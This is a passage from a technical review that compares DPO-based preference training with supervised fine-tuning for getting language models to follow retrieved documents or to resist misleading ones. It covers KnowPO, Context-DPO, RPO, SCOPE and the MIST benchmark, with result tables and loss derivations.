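The training data were general chat, and the final answers in the analysis are the ones each model ended up giving, whether or not they were good. If the same pattern holds for conflicting documents, using answers from memory as the rejected responses should help most with kinds of conflict missing from the training data. SFT has trouble with those cases. Goyal and colleagues found that training on swapped names did not help with altered famous phrases.

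## How much does preference training improve on supervised fine-tuning?

The gain from preference training differs widely between the two central studies. In KnowPO, SFT on the new training data produced most of the improvement, and DPO then added about 5 points of adherence on average. In Context-DPO, SFT changed almost nothing, while DPO raised the context-answer rate by 9 to 50 points. DPO also did better in experiments with real search results, but most of these used different training answers for the two methods, so the loss may not explain all of DPO's advantage.

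### What KnowPO competed against

Zhang and colleagues trained two models, Baichuan2-7B-Chat and Llama2-13B-Chat, and tested them on three sets of questions. The SQuAD 2.0 set has 2,737 questions with conflicting contexts and 1,908 with irrelevant ones, built in the same way as the training data. KNOT has 3,500 and 2,000, and RGB has only 200 of each. The comparison included the untrained models and five other methods:

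- **Opinion-based prompting** presents the passage as somebody's claim and asks what that person thinks, so that the question is no longer about the facts.
- **Chain of thought** puts a few worked examples in the prompt, which lead the model to reason step by step.
- **Chain of thought with verification** also has the model write questions that check its uncertain steps, and revise them using the retrieved documents.
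- **Context-aware decoding (CAD)** leaves the model and the prompt alone and changes how it picks each word.
- **KAFT** is the supervised method from 2022. Zhang and colleagues retrained it on conflicts that they built from SQuAD 2.0 according to its recipe.

CAD computes the scores for the next word twice, once with the documents and once without, and combines them as

(1 + α) × score with documents − α × score without documents,

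where α is a positive number. Suppose that "Harris" scores 2.0 with the passage and 0 without it, while "Biden" scores 2.7 with the passage and 4.0 without it. Ordinary decoding picks "Biden". With α at 0.5, "Harris" gets 3.0 and "Biden" gets 2.05, so the model now answers from the passage.

The table gives the SQuAD 2.0 results in percent, including those for models that went through only one of KnowPO's two training stages.

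| Method | Baichuan2-7B: adherence | Baichuan2-7B: noise robustness | Llama2-13B: adherence | Llama2-13B: noise robustness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 43.51 | 9.80 | 52.71 | 11.95 |
| Opinion-based prompting | 53.74 | 8.60 | 60.76 | 10.59 |
| Chain of thought | 54.65 | 10.20 | 57.13 | 12.85 |
| Chain of thought with verification | 44.83 | 8.41 | 54.52 | 10.17 |
| CAD | 35.83 | 7.50 | 41.73 | 10.94 |
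| KAFT | 58.83 | 21.43 | 65.73 | 34.34 |
| KnowPO, SFT stage only | 71.09 | 36.50 | 75.96 | 42.87 |
| KnowPO, DPO stage only | 69.39 | 37.50 | 74.73 | 42.86 |
| KnowPO, both stages | 80.64 | 38.77 | 76.11 | 44.64 |

Prompting made the models use their documents more, but no prompt raised noise robustness by a full point on this test. KAFT was the best of the rival methods in every case except Baichuan2-7B's adherence on RGB, where opinion-based prompting reached 79.5 percent and KAFT reached 75.0 percent.

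CAD did worse than no intervention on both measures, with both models and on all three test sets. Its lower adherence is surprising because CAD is designed to amplify the documents' influence. Zhang and colleagues blame it for making responses less coherent. Chen, Wang and Hu (2026) found in *SFAD* that CAD's effect depends heavily on the task and the version. With Qwen3-14B, plain CAD lowered accuracy on TriviaQA from 53.9 to 41.4 percent, but AdaCAD, a variant that adapts to each case, raised it to 82.1 percent. On XSum, a summarisation test, plain CAD raised a score for consistency with the source from 72.9 to 84.3. KnowPO's comparison therefore probably understates what decoding methods can achieve, although both versions of CAD took at least twice as long to produce an answer.

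### Where the 37 percent comes from

KnowPO's abstract reports that it outperforms earlier methods by over 37 percent. This is a relative gain in Baichuan2-7B's adherence on SQuAD 2.0, which is 80.64 percent with KnowPO and 58.83 percent with KAFT, a difference of 21.8 percentage points. It is the largest of six relative gains in adherence over the best rival method, and the other five range from 14 to 28 percent.

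KAFT and KnowPO were trained on different data. The SQuAD 2.0 test uses the same four-document design as KnowPO's training contexts, which gives any model trained on KnowPO's data an advantage. SFT alone on that data brought Baichuan2-7B to 71.09 percent, which accounts for more than half of KnowPO's 21.8-point lead over KAFT. For Llama2-13B on the same test, SFT accounted for 10.2 points of the 10.4-point lead.

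The ablation, in which Zhang and colleagues removed one training stage at a time, is a better measure of what DPO contributes. The next table gives the differences in percentage points.

| Model and test set | Measure | SFT over the untrained model | DPO after SFT, over SFT | DPO alone, over SFT alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baichuan2-7B, SQuAD 2.0 | Adherence | +27.58 | +9.55 | −1.70 |
| | Noise robustness | +26.70 | +2.27 | +1.00 |
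| Baichuan2-7B, RGB | Adherence | +24.50 | +4.00 | +3.00 |
| | Noise robustness | +7.00 | +6.00 | +4.00 |
| Baichuan2-7B, KNOT | Adherence | +38.03 | +5.50 | +2.47 |
| | Noise robustness | +28.85 | +3.23 | +2.26 |
| Llama2-13B, SQuAD 2.0 | Adherence | +23.25 | +0.15 | −1.23 |
| | Noise robustness | +30.92 | +1.77 | −0.01 |
| Llama2-13B, RGB | Adherence | +11.00 | +3.50 | +1.00 |
| | Noise robustness | +10.00 | +2.50 | −1.00 |
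| Llama2-13B, KNOT | Adherence | +20.62 | +6.75 | −0.89 |
| | Noise robustness | +14.54 | +2.07 | +0.53 |

On average, SFT raised adherence by 24.2 points and noise robustness by 19.7. The DPO stage then added 4.9 points to adherence and 3.0 to noise robustness, so more than four fifths of the total rise in each measure came from SFT.

Adding DPO after SFT improved all twelve scores, and it never raised adherence while lowering noise robustness, as prompting often did. But we can't tell from the ablation how much of the improvement comes from the preference loss. A model that goes through both stages gets more training than one that stops after SFT, and another round of SFT on the same data might have produced some of the gains.

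Zhang and colleagues also say that preference learning slightly outperforms SFT in improving the use of external knowledge, but their figures support this only weakly. DPO alone beat SFT alone in seven of the twelve comparisons, but in only three of the six for adherence, the measure closest to use of external knowledge. On average, DPO scored 0.8 points higher than SFT. It scored 1.8 points higher for Baichuan2-7B and 0.3 points lower for Llama2-13B. Some of the larger differences are on RGB, where 3 points is six questions.

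The models were still far from robust to noise after both training stages. They kept their memory answer on only 37 to 45 percent of the questions with irrelevant contexts, though some of the remaining responses may have been refusals rather than errors.

### A much larger gap in Context-DPO

Bi and colleagues trained four models on ConFiQA and compared Context-DPO with two prompts and SFT. The simpler prompt adds "based on the given text" to the question. The other begins "Bob said", quotes the passage and asks for the answer "in Bob's opinion". The SFT baseline uses only the faithful answers from the preference pairs.

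The table shows how often each model gave the context answer, in percent. The Natural Questions passages have swapped names, like those in the 2021 experiments.

| Model | Test | Untrained | "Bob said" prompt | SFT | Context-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama2-7B | ConFiQA, single-hop | 61.5 | 77.3 | 63.2 | 92.3 |
| | Natural Questions | 50.8 | 77.8 | 51.5 | 88.9 |
| Llama3-8B | ConFiQA, single-hop | 35.8 | 32.7 | 36.9 | 69.7 |
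| | Natural Questions | 60.7 | 87.4 | 61.8 | 98.4 |
| Mistral-7B | ConFiQA, single-hop | 39.3 | 60.3 | 39.4 | 78.6 |
| | Natural Questions | 54.5 | 85.0 | 56.2 | 94.7 |
| Qwen2-7B | ConFiQA, single-hop | 24.0 | 58.0 | 24.8 | 74.3 |
| | Natural Questions | 54.8 | 87.0 | 55.7 | 92.5 |

DPO looks necessary here. SFT raised Qwen2-7B's score on single-hop questions from 24.0 to 24.8 percent, while DPO raised it to 74.3 percent. DPO also cut the rate at which the model gave the real-world answer from 43.3 to 11.6 percent, so the model did not simply start giving both answers.

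The results on multi-hop questions follow the same pattern. Across all of ConFiQA, preference training after SFT changed scores by between −0.3 and +2.1 points.

Bi and colleagues report gains of 35 to 280 percent in their summary. These gains are relative, so they depend a good deal on how badly the untrained model did. The 280 percent figure is for Qwen2-7B and averages three relative gains. One of these is a rise from 10.0 to 54.9 percent on questions whose facts are all false, which counts as a 449 percent gain and pulls the average up. In percentage points, Qwen2-7B improved by an average of 45 across the three parts of ConFiQA.

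Prompting without further training did surprisingly well compared with Context-DPO, although trained models needed no special wording. With the "Bob said" prompt, Llama2-7B scored 52.0 percent on questions with one false fact in a chain, compared with 54.3 for Context-DPO, and 50.7 compared with 52.7 when all the facts were false. On Natural Questions, Context-DPO's lead over the prompt ranged from 5.5 to 11.1 points. But the prompt was unreliable, since it lowered Llama3-8B's score on every part of ConFiQA.

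Scoring is also more lenient on Natural Questions than on ConFiQA. Untrained Llama3-8B's responses matched the swapped name 60.7 percent of the time and the original name 69.5 percent of the time. These add up to 130 percent, so at least 30 percent of the responses must have contained both names, and those would get no credit under ConFiQA's rule.

### Why did SFT barely change these models?

SFT on KnowPO's data raised adherence by 11 to 38 points, including on two test sets that Zhang and colleagues did not use for training. KAFT also worked, as did training with documents in Lee and colleagues' experiments. These results are hard to reconcile with Bi and colleagues' conclusion that SFT fails to generalise the aim of following the context and that comparing pairs of answers captures it better, though that conclusion may be partly right.

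There is also a theoretical reason to suspect that SFT barely changed the models. ConFiQA's faithful answers contradict facts that the models usually know, so they should be improbable at first and produce large SFT updates in favour of the context answer. If SFT had substantially lowered the loss on these examples, the models should at least have given the context answer on similar questions. Instead, their scores hardly changed, as would happen if the learning rate was too low or the training too short.

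The published details are not enough to tell whether the SFT baseline had learned its training examples. Bi and colleagues report a batch size of 4 for DPO, with gradients accumulated over 8 batches, but give no learning rate or number of epochs for either method. They plot the DPO training loss, which converged. A similar plot for SFT would show whether the baseline had learned its examples too.

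The paper also omits how the 18,000 questions were split between training and testing. Any overlap would inflate the scores, but it can't explain the weak baseline, because SFT would benefit too. Even a random split would leave the training and test data similar, because the questions draw on the same limited set of people, places and things, and all the training answers use the same sentence templates. This is less of a concern for the Natural Questions results, since those questions and passages come from elsewhere.

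The exact-match scores, which allow no words around the context answer, are another clue. On single-hop questions, Llama2-7B's exact-match score was 0.5 percent before training, 0.4 percent after SFT and 64.7 percent after DPO. The rise after DPO is odd because both answers in Context-DPO's pairs are full sentences, and a model that imitated them would almost never match exactly. The displacement that Razin and colleagues described may explain the rise, if it moved probability from both answers to the bare name.

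Shorter responses alone would help a little under ConFiQA's rule, because a response that gives only the context's answer cannot also contain the original one. But they can't be the main reason for DPO's lead, because Mistral-7B's context-answer rate doubled after DPO even though only 10.7 percent of its responses matched the expected answer exactly.

Later work that reran both methods found a much smaller gap. *Teaching Large Language Models to Maintain Contextual Faithfulness* (2025) includes SFT and Context-DPO baselines for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and a second model with 7 billion parameters. Its tests include ConFiQA, questions with swapped names, and ordinary factual questions. On the two overall averages reported for each model, Context-DPO scored higher than SFT by 3.1 and 3.4 points with the larger model and by 2.8 and 2.2 points with the smaller one. SFT scored higher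 on 4 of the 24 individual results.

Averages that include ordinary questions will naturally show a smaller gap than a test made up only of conflicts. But Context-DPO's biggest lead on any individual score was 22.8 points, less than half the 49.5-point gap between the two methods for Qwen2-7B on single-hop questions. The closer scores could reflect a better SFT baseline, a weaker version of Context-DPO, or both. There is some evidence for a weaker version. When Tang and colleagues used Context-DPO as a baseline for SSFO, it raised Llama-3-8B's score on swapped names by only 9.3 points, whereas Bi and colleagues' own version had raised it by 37.7 points on a similar test.

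One later study, by Chen and colleagues, does agree with Bi and colleagues. They wanted a small model that follows its documents closely, so that it could correct a larger model's output during generation. They built a preference dataset, ConFide, by corrupting faithful answers, for example by swapping in another name from the source text, changing a number or negating a statement. On 200 held-out conflict cases, Qwen3-1.7B still relied heavily on memory after SFT on ConFide, while the versions trained with DPO shifted to relying on the context.

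Unlike ConFiQA, ConFide corrupts the answers and leaves the source texts unchanged, so its faithful answers often agree with what a model already knows. Work by Goyal and colleagues suggests that SFT on such examples does little to make a model depend on its context, regardless of which loss might do better. DPO at least has a corrupted answer to train against, which the source text contradicts.

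### Tests with real search results

Planted conflicts make it easy to see which source a model used, but a search system returns a mixture of useful, partly useful and useless documents, most of them true. Three studies compared preference training with SFT on this kind of mixture. They score answers for correctness, so they measure adherence only indirectly.

The cleanest comparison comes from Wu, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *PA-RAG*. They first gave Llama2-7B-Chat ordinary SFT on answers that ChatGPT-3.5 had written from Wikipedia passages. Two further stages of training followed:

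1. **Informativeness.** Every passage in the prompt contains an answer. The chosen response includes all the answers. The rejected response comes from the model itself, after the researchers removed some of the passages, so it is incomplete.
2. **Robustness.** The prompt also has four useless passages, two on the topic and two on other subjects. The chosen response is again complete, and the rejected response is an incomplete one that the model wrote when given the useless passages.

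Wu and colleagues compared DPO with SFT on the chosen responses by running these stages with each method from the same starting point. The table gives the percentage of expected answers that appeared in the responses. The training data did not include TriviaQA.

| Training | ASQA | WebQuestions | Natural Questions | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 37.98 | 42.76 | 54.59 | 68.51 |
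| SFT, stage 1 | 38.93 | 43.69 | 54.84 | 69.10 |
| SFT, stages 1 and 2 | 32.17 | 37.02 | 47.01 | 62.56 |
| DPO, stage 1 | 43.95 | 47.75 | 60.11 | 71.61 |
| DPO, stages 1 and 2 | 46.37 | 48.03 | 62.99 | 72.36 |

After the first stage, SFT had gained less than a point on each test and DPO between 3 and 6 points. Both methods used the same prompts and chosen responses, so this is strong evidence that the rejected responses helped. This makes sense because the chosen responses were of the same kind as those in the earlier round of SFT, so the model had little left to learn from imitating them. The rejected responses contained mistakes that the model was still making.

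The second stage is harder to interpret. SFT lost 6 to 8 points and ended below the starting point, while DPO improved further. Wu and colleagues attribute SFT's loss to catastrophic forgetting, in which training on a new task erases an earlier one. The learning rate may have contributed. They used 0.00002 for the initial SFT and a tenth of that for the two DPO stages. If the SFT arm kept the higher rate, its larger updates made forgetting more likely.

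DPO had this problem too. When Wu and colleagues ran the robustness stage first, the TriviaQA score fell from 68.5 to 37.5 percent, and adding the informativeness stage afterwards raised it to 71.3 percent. Mixing the two kinds of pairs in one stage reduced the score from 68.5 to 45.7 percent. KnowPO also mixes pairs with opposite aims but had no comparable drop, perhaps because Zhang and colleagues balanced the mix and standardised the answers.

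In *RAG-DDR*, Li, Mei and colleagues (2025) train a system of two models, one that selects which retrieved documents to keep and another that writes the answer. The second model produces several answers to each question, some with the documents and some without. The highest-scoring answer becomes the chosen one in a preference pair, and the lowest-scoring becomes the rejected one. If the documents are misleading, the best answer may well be one from memory, so the pairs can reward the model for using either source. Li and colleagues train the first model in a similar way.

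The SFT baseline is a reimplementation of RA-DIT, an earlier method that trains the answering model on reference answers. The comparison is fairest when the document-selecting model is left untrained in both cases. The table gives accuracy in percent, except for MARCO QA and Wizard of Wikipedia, which use measures of overlap with a reference text.

| Answering model | Training | Natural Questions | TriviaQA | MARCO QA | HotpotQA | T-REx | Wizard of Wikipedia |
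|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniCPM-2.4B | None | 42.2 | 79.5 | 16.7 | 26.7 | 22.1 | 14.4 |
| | SFT | 41.8 | 78.6 | 19.6 | 26.1 | 25.2 | 15.7 |
| | DPO | 46.8 | 81.7 | 28.3 | 31.2 | 32.2 | 17.0 |
| Llama3-8B | None | 46.2 | 84.0 | 20.6 | 30.1 | 26.9 | 12.5 |
| | SFT | 46.2 | 87.4 | 20.3 | 34.9 | 41.7 | 14.8 |
| | DPO | 50.2 | 87.8 | 25.2 | 36.9 | 36.2 | 14.8 |

DPO beat SFT on all six tests with the smaller model. With Llama3-8B, it scored higher on four, tied on one and scored 5.5 points lower on T-REx, which tests looking up single facts. Training the document-selecting model and then running a second round of DPO on the whole system narrowed that deficit to 1.1 points.

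Li and colleagues also divided the questions by what the search had found. The following figures are for Llama3-8B on Natural Questions, with the whole system trained for one round. When a retrieved document contained the answer, SFT got 64.1 percent right and DPO 69.5 percent. On questions that the untrained model could answer correctly from memory, adding documents reduced its accuracy from 100 to 80.0 percent. The SFT model scored 81.0 percent on these questions and the DPO model 88.4 percent. DPO improved on SFT both in using helpful documents and in keeping correct answers from memory, the combination KnowPO aims for.

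However, the two arms differ in their training answers as well as their loss. SFT trained the model to imitate short reference answers, and its responses became much shorter. DPO used answers the model had written itself, and response length stayed close to the original. A useful third arm would apply SFT to the model's own highest-scoring answers. If it did nearly as well as DPO, the source of the answers would matter more than the rejected examples.

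The third study shows how much the choice of targets can matter. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Stable-RAG*, studied a different fault, in which a model may change its answer when the same five documents appear in a different order. They tested Llama3-8B and Qwen3-8B on three question sets with two search systems, and counted how often a response contained the right answer. SFT lowered the average from 45.7 to 42.1 percent for Llama3-8B and from 48.1 to 41.2 percent for Qwen3-8B. Their method, which uses DPO to make the answers both correct and consistent across orders, reached 52.3 and 50.3 percent respectively.

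The SFT model was at a disadvantage because it was trained to answer "I don't know" whenever no document contained the correct answer, even if it could have answered from memory, and the scoring counted every refusal as wrong. On TriviaQA, Llama3-8B answered 55.9 percent of the questions correctly without any documents. After SFT, its score there fell from 63.9 to 55.5 percent with one of the search systems, while its score on Natural Questions rose slightly. In Stable-RAG's preference pairs, "I don't know" is preferred only when the documents lack the answer and the model also gets the question wrong in every document order tried.

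*Stable-RAG* also includes an ordinary DPO arm without the consistency requirement. With Llama3-8B, this arm averaged 50.3 percent, 8.2 points more than SFT and only 2 points less than the full method. The 8.2 points should not all be credited to the preference loss, because the SFT arm had learned to abstain so readily. SFT with a more sensible rule for when to abstain might have made up much of the difference.

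### What a fair comparison must hold fixed

The SFT and DPO models should start from the same model and be trained on the same prompts and chosen answers, so that DPO adds only the rejected answers. PA-RAG's first stage meets this standard. Context-DPO also meets it as described, but its SFT baseline barely changes the model, so the comparison needs evidence that the SFT training worked, such as the loss on the training examples.

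Researchers comparing DPO and SFT on the same data should still choose the settings for each method separately, using questions that aren't in the final test. A learning rate that suits DPO may be too low for SFT to achieve much, and one that suits SFT may make DPO unstable. Researchers should choose when to stop training in the same way, because adherence can peak early in SFT and then decline, as Goyal and colleagues found.

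The comparison should also account for the amount of training. When DPO follows SFT, as in KnowPO, the baseline should be a model that gets further SFT instead of DPO. Even with the same number of epochs, DPO uses more compute, because it processes two answers per prompt and also needs their probabilities from the reference model.

The test questions should involve different people, places and facts from the training questions, and both models should get the same prompt. The test should include irrelevant contexts as well as conflicting ones. The results should also include answer length and refusals if the scoring is sensitive to them.

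Small differences need a statistical test. KnowPO's smallest gain, the 0.15 points of adherence that DPO added to Llama2-13B on SQuAD 2.0, amounts to about four questions out of 2,737. *Context-Grounding Gains Are Mediated by Pre-existing Machinery* (2026), an audit of SFT, DPO and a reinforcement-learning method, uses an exact McNemar test, which counts only the questions that one model gets right and the other gets wrong. To decide whether two methods are equivalent, it compares results over four training runs with different random seeds. Its SFT and DPO arms differ in their data and number of epochs, so they do not isolate the effect of the loss, but its statistical methods would suit a study that did.

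## Can a model learn when not to follow its context?

The more reliably a model follows documents that contradict its memory, the more reliably it repeats their mistakes. Context-DPO is an extreme case, because every chosen answer in its training data is based on a planted falsehood. Training a model to follow its documents may be acceptable when they are trustworthy, such as a company's own manuals, but a web search also returns errors, rumours and deliberate lies. Some researchers have therefore built preference pairs in which the chosen answer is the true one, whether it comes from the documents or from memory. Training on these pairs makes models harder to mislead, but there is much less evidence that models learn to judge whether a document is reliable.

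### Why irrelevant documents are not enough

KnowPO's irrelevant-context pairs reward a model for ignoring a document only when the document doesn't answer the question. They therefore train the model to detect whether a document contains an answer, but not to check whether that answer is correct. For example, a passage falsely reporting that Mark Kelly has replaced Joe Biden as the presumed nominee still answers the question of who the nominee is, so KnowPO's rule classes it as a conflicting context and makes "Mark Kelly" the preferred answer.

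Huang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *To Trust or Not to Trust?*, use the term "situated faithfulness" for the ability to answer correctly whether the context is right or wrong. They test each question twice, once with a correct context and once with an incorrect one, and average the two accuracies. An incorrect context can't help the model with a question it couldn't already answer, so accuracy with incorrect contexts can't exceed the model's accuracy from memory.

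A model that knows the answers to 60 percent of the questions would average 60 percent if it always answered from memory. If it always followed its context, it would score 100 percent with correct contexts and 0 with incorrect ones, an average of 50. If it always picked the right source, it would average 80.

GPT-4o wrote many of the incorrect contexts by altering correct ones, and Huang and colleagues also collected Reddit posts that contained real factual mistakes. Open and proprietary models relied too much on the context, whether or not it was accurate, as they had in ClashEval.

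To recognise when not to follow a document, a model needs some sign that the document is wrong. The document might contradict something the model has learned well, conflict with a calculation, disagree with other documents or come from an unreliable source. A model whose training ended in spring 2024 has few such signs for reports about that year's election. What it learned in training contradicts the true report about Harris and the false report about Kelly equally, and no set of preference pairs can supply the missing fact.

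### How RPO finds real conflicts

Retrieval Preference Optimization (RPO), which Yan, Liu and Ling (2025), in *RPO*, developed for ordinary search results, uses the model's own mistakes to decide which source to prefer:

1. Ask the model a question without documents, then ask it again with the retrieved documents.
2. Keep the question only if exactly one of the two answers is correct.
3. Fine-tune the model on these questions with SFT.
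4. Repeat the first two steps with the fine-tuned model.
5. Train on the new pairs, with the correct answer as the chosen one.

The resulting pairs are of two types. In the first, the model answered incorrectly from memory but correctly with the documents, which must contain the true answer. In the second, it answered correctly from memory, but the documents led it to a wrong answer. As in KnowPO, the preferred source changes from pair to pair, but here it depends on which answer is true rather than on whether the documents contain an answer.

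Unlike Zhang and colleagues' method, RPO requires one answer to be right and the other wrong, because a conflict between two wrong answers gives no reason to prefer either source. One advantage over KnowPO is that RPO uses misleading documents from a real search system and errors the model actually made.

### The reward for retrieved text

RPO also changes the DPO loss. With D for the retrieved documents and |D| for their length in tokens, the margin becomes

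m = β { log [π_θ(y_w | x, D) / π_ref(y_w | x, D)] − log [π_θ(y_l | x, D) / π_ref(y_l | x, D)] } ± (β/|D|) log [π_θ(D | x) / π_ref(D | x)].

The part in braces is ordinary DPO. The last term measures how much more probable training has made the text of the documents, given only the question. Its sign is positive if the chosen answer came from the documents and negative if it came from the model's memory, so training makes helpful documents more probable and misleading ones less probable. Dividing by |D| keeps long documents from outweighing the answers.

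At test time the model reads the documents but doesn't write them, so this term can affect its answers only through the weights that both tasks share. Yan and colleagues hope the term makes the model aware of relevance.

The derivation supports the loss less well than it first appears to. It treats the answer and the retrieved text R as a joint output with the reward

r(x, y, R) = β log [π(y | x, R) / π_ref(y | x, R)] + β log [π(R | x) / π_ref(R | x)] + β log Y(x),

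where Y(x) depends only on the question and cancels within a pair. If both answers have the same documents, the middle term cancels too, which leaves ordinary DPO. The middle term survives if one answer has documents and the other has none, but then the memory answer should be scored without documents. RPO's loss scores both answers with the documents and keeps the extra term anyway. That makes it a reasonable heuristic, to be judged by its results.

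### Are the objections to DPO sound?

Yan and colleagues justify their method with three objections to using DPO with retrieved documents.

One objection is that the penalty keeps the trained model close to the reference model, which is given the documents and tends to follow them. The penalty should therefore preserve that tendency even when the model's memory is right. This is true in principle, but its importance depends on β. Suppose the reference model gives a false context answer a probability of 0.9 and the true memory answer 0.1, and that the true answer earns a reward of 1 and the false one 0. The formula for the best model then gives the true answer a probability of only 23 percent if β is 1, but more than 99.9 percent if β is 0.1. RPO's objective contains the same penalty, so the objection applies to RPO as well.

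Another objection, that the normalising term, Z, doesn't cancel, is correct only if the loss scores the memory answer without documents and the context answer with them. Z cancels in the loss that Bi and colleagues give for Context-DPO, and in KnowPO, SSFO and RPO itself, because each uses one prompt for both answers.

The remaining objection applies when the answers do share a prompt. A model that has just read a misleading document may be very unlikely to give its memory answer, so the chosen answer is in a sense fabricated. If the gap between the two answers' log-probabilities is large enough, the trained model will still prefer the document's answer. Yan and Ling (2025) prove this in the first version of the paper by assuming that training can change each answer's log-probability by only a small amount, and that the initial gap is more than twice that amount. The conclusion follows, but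 DPO does not guarantee that limit. Its penalty restrains the average change, but the log-probability of an individual answer can still change a lot, as Razin and colleagues' experiments showed.

RPO doesn't avoid this problem either, since it obtains the memory answer without documents and then scores it with them. Other methods use answers closer to those the model might give after reading the documents. *All That Glitters is Not Gold* (Hao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) shows the model all the documents and adds a phrase such as "According to documents 1 and 5" to steer it towards good or bad ones. Correct answers based on the good documents become the chosen ones, and incorrect answers based on the bad documents become the rejected ones. Training then uses plain DPO, without the steering phrase.

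Liu, Jiang and colleagues (*ROSERAG*) give the model the true answer and ask it to explain how the documents lead to it. From the explanations that reach the right answer, they choose the one to which the model assigns the lowest probability and pair it with the most probable of the model's ordinary responses, because they expect the widest gap in probability to give the strongest correction. This is the opposite of what one would do to address Yan and colleagues' concern, although *ROSERAG* uses a different loss that needs no reference model.

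### What RPO achieves

The table gives accuracy in percent. Yan and colleagues trained only on Natural Questions.

| Model | Training | PopQA | Natural Questions | TriviaQA | RGB |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama2-7B | None | 48.8 | 22.0 | 52.5 | 91.6 |
| | SFT | 51.3 | 36.0 | 54.3 | 94.6 |
| | SFT, then DPO | 53.6 | 43.5 | 51.7 | 96.3 |
| | SFT, then RPO | 55.8 | 45.3 | 57.6 | 97.3 |
| | RPO without SFT | 52.5 | 34.9 | 50.1 | 90.6 |
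| Llama3-8B-Instruct | None | 59.0 | 41.3 | 65.8 | 96.3 |
| | SFT, then RPO | 65.4 | 51.9 | 74.4 | 100.0 |

The DPO row differs from the RPO row only in lacking the term for the retrieved text, which raised scores by 1.0 to 5.9 points. Plain DPO did better than SFT on three of the four tests, so it is reasonably well suited to the task. SFT gave the biggest improvement, but only when the training data were limited to conflicts. Without that filter, accuracy fell to 80.0 percent on RGB and below the untrained model's on PopQA and TriviaQA.

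These tests mostly measure how well a model uses good documents. Yan and colleagues sorted PopQA's questions by whether Llama2-7B knew the answer and whether the search had succeeded:

| | Retrieval correct | Retrieval incorrect |
|---|---|---|
| Model correct from memory | 15.8% | 6.4% |
| Model incorrect from memory | 42.3% | 35.5% |

A model that read its documents perfectly would score 58.1 percent if it always followed them, and 64.5 percent if it fell back on memory when it should. RPO's 55.8 percent is below both, so better reading alone could account for its gain over the untrained model. However, Yan and colleagues report that RPO improved accuracy on both kinds of conflict, while SFT did not.

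They also tested the case most relevant here, where all the retrieved information was wrong. Llama2-7B answered 18.6 percent of PopQA questions correctly before training, 19.5 percent after SFT, 19.3 percent after DPO and 23.5 percent after RPO. Plain DPO barely improved the model's resistance to false documents, which fits Yan and colleagues' criticism, though their proof doesn't establish it.

The mix of pairs may be a simpler explanation. If conflicts in the training data were split as in PopQA, pairs that favour the documents would outnumber pairs that favour memory by more than six to one. KnowPO's experiments with the ratio of pairs suggest that such a mix would make a model rely more on its documents. Balancing the pairs would show how much of RPO's advantage depends on the extra term.

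RPO's gain on wrong documents may also not have come from better judgement. The untrained model could answer 22.2 percent of all PopQA questions from memory, but only about 15 percent of those on which the search failed. RPO's score of 23.5 percent is above both figures, so some of it probably comes from knowledge picked up in training, lucky guesses or useful text in documents counted as incorrect.

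Hao and colleagues checked whether training had improved their Llama-3-8B's memory by asking it the test questions without documents. It scored within about two points of the original model on all four datasets, so its gains with documents didn't come from a better memory. On Natural Questions, an instruction to use internal knowledge when the documents were no help raised accuracy from 56.5 to 65.1 percent without any training, compared with 62.9 percent for DPO alone and 67.1 percent for the two together. When none of the five documents contained the true answer, the full method scored only 22.9 percent.

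### MIST: one question, four contexts

A model that ignores all documents is immune to false ones, so a test of resistance alone can reward the wrong behaviour. Sun and colleagues built a benchmark called MIST (Misleading Signal Testbed) to catch this. It has 1,000 questions, of which 800 come from existing tests of mathematics, science, general knowledge and reasoning. Annotators wrote the other 200. Each question appears in four versions:

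- **Clean:** no added context.
- **Misleading:** a context that points to a plausible wrong answer.
- **Correct:** a context of the same style, type of source and apparent confidence that points to the right answer.
- **Irrelevant:** a context of similar length that gives no answer.

One question asks which pack of a product has the lowest price per unit: eight for $14, three for $6 or 24 for $36. The misleading version adds that a solutions PDF marks the pack of three as the answer. Qwen3-4B answered the other versions correctly but chose the pack of three with this note included.

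The main measure, here called the flip rate, is the share of questions answered correctly in the clean version that the model gets wrong in the misleading version. This excludes questions that were too hard for the model anyway. GPT-5.5 had the lowest flip rate of the models tested, at 10.5 percent, and Claude Opus 4.8 had a rate of 12.0 percent. The apparent source of the wrong answer greatly affected the rate. GPT-5.5 flipped on 25.5 percent of questions when the wrong answer appeared in a retrieved document, and on none when it was presented as the user's own belief.

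### How SCOPE trains on all four

Sun and colleagues' training method, Selective Context Preference Optimization (SCOPE), uses the ordinary DPO loss. They ran each model on a separate set of 5,000 questions and looked for cases where a misleading context produced a wrong answer. That answer and its reasoning become the rejected response. The chosen response is normally the model's own correct response to the clean version of the question. If the model has no correct response, it tries again with a hint that is left out of the training prompt.

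The same pair then goes into training four times, once with each version of the question, with equal weight each time. This produced 1,393 sets of four for Qwen3-4B and 2,360 for Llama-3.2-3B.

Sun and colleagues compared SCOPE with four alternatives. The first is a prompt that warns the model that the context may be unreliable. The second is SFT on the same four versions and the same chosen answers, without the rejected ones. The third is DPO on the misleading versions only. The fourth is on-policy self-distillation, which trains the model on responses it generates during training, with diagnostic feedback on them. All figures in the table are percentages.

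| Model | Method | Clean | Misleading | Correct | Irrelevant | Flip rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | None | 94.5 | 62.5 | 98.1 | 92.6 | 35.0 |
| | Warning prompt | 92.8 | 80.2 | 96.5 | 94.0 | 18.3 |
| | SFT | 93.4 | 81.0 | 96.7 | 92.8 | 17.4 |
| | DPO, misleading only | 91.7 | 80.5 | 95.4 | 92.5 | 19.1 |
| | Self-distillation | 93.2 | 80.3 | 95.9 | 91.2 | 20.1 |
| | SCOPE | 95.0 | 80.7 | 98.1 | 94.3 | 16.3 |
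| Llama-3.2-3B | None | 69.5 | 54.4 | 78.5 | 69.3 | 31.5 |
| | Warning prompt | 69.0 | 62.0 | 77.2 | 71.1 | 21.6 |
| | SFT | 67.5 | 61.7 | 73.5 | 68.7 | 20.4 |
| | DPO, misleading only | 70.9 | 63.3 | 56.4 | 70.6 | 23.3 |
| | Self-distillation | 63.0 | 51.7 | 73.7 | 63.7 | 34.1 |
| | SCOPE | 72.0 | 63.1 | 80.0 | 71.6 | 20.6 |

After DPO on misleading cases only, Llama answered 70.9 percent of questions correctly without context, but only 56.4 percent with a context that pointed to the right answer. It had apparently learned to reject suggested answers, including correct ones. After the same training, a correct context still raised Qwen3-4B's accuracy by 3.7 points, about as much as before.

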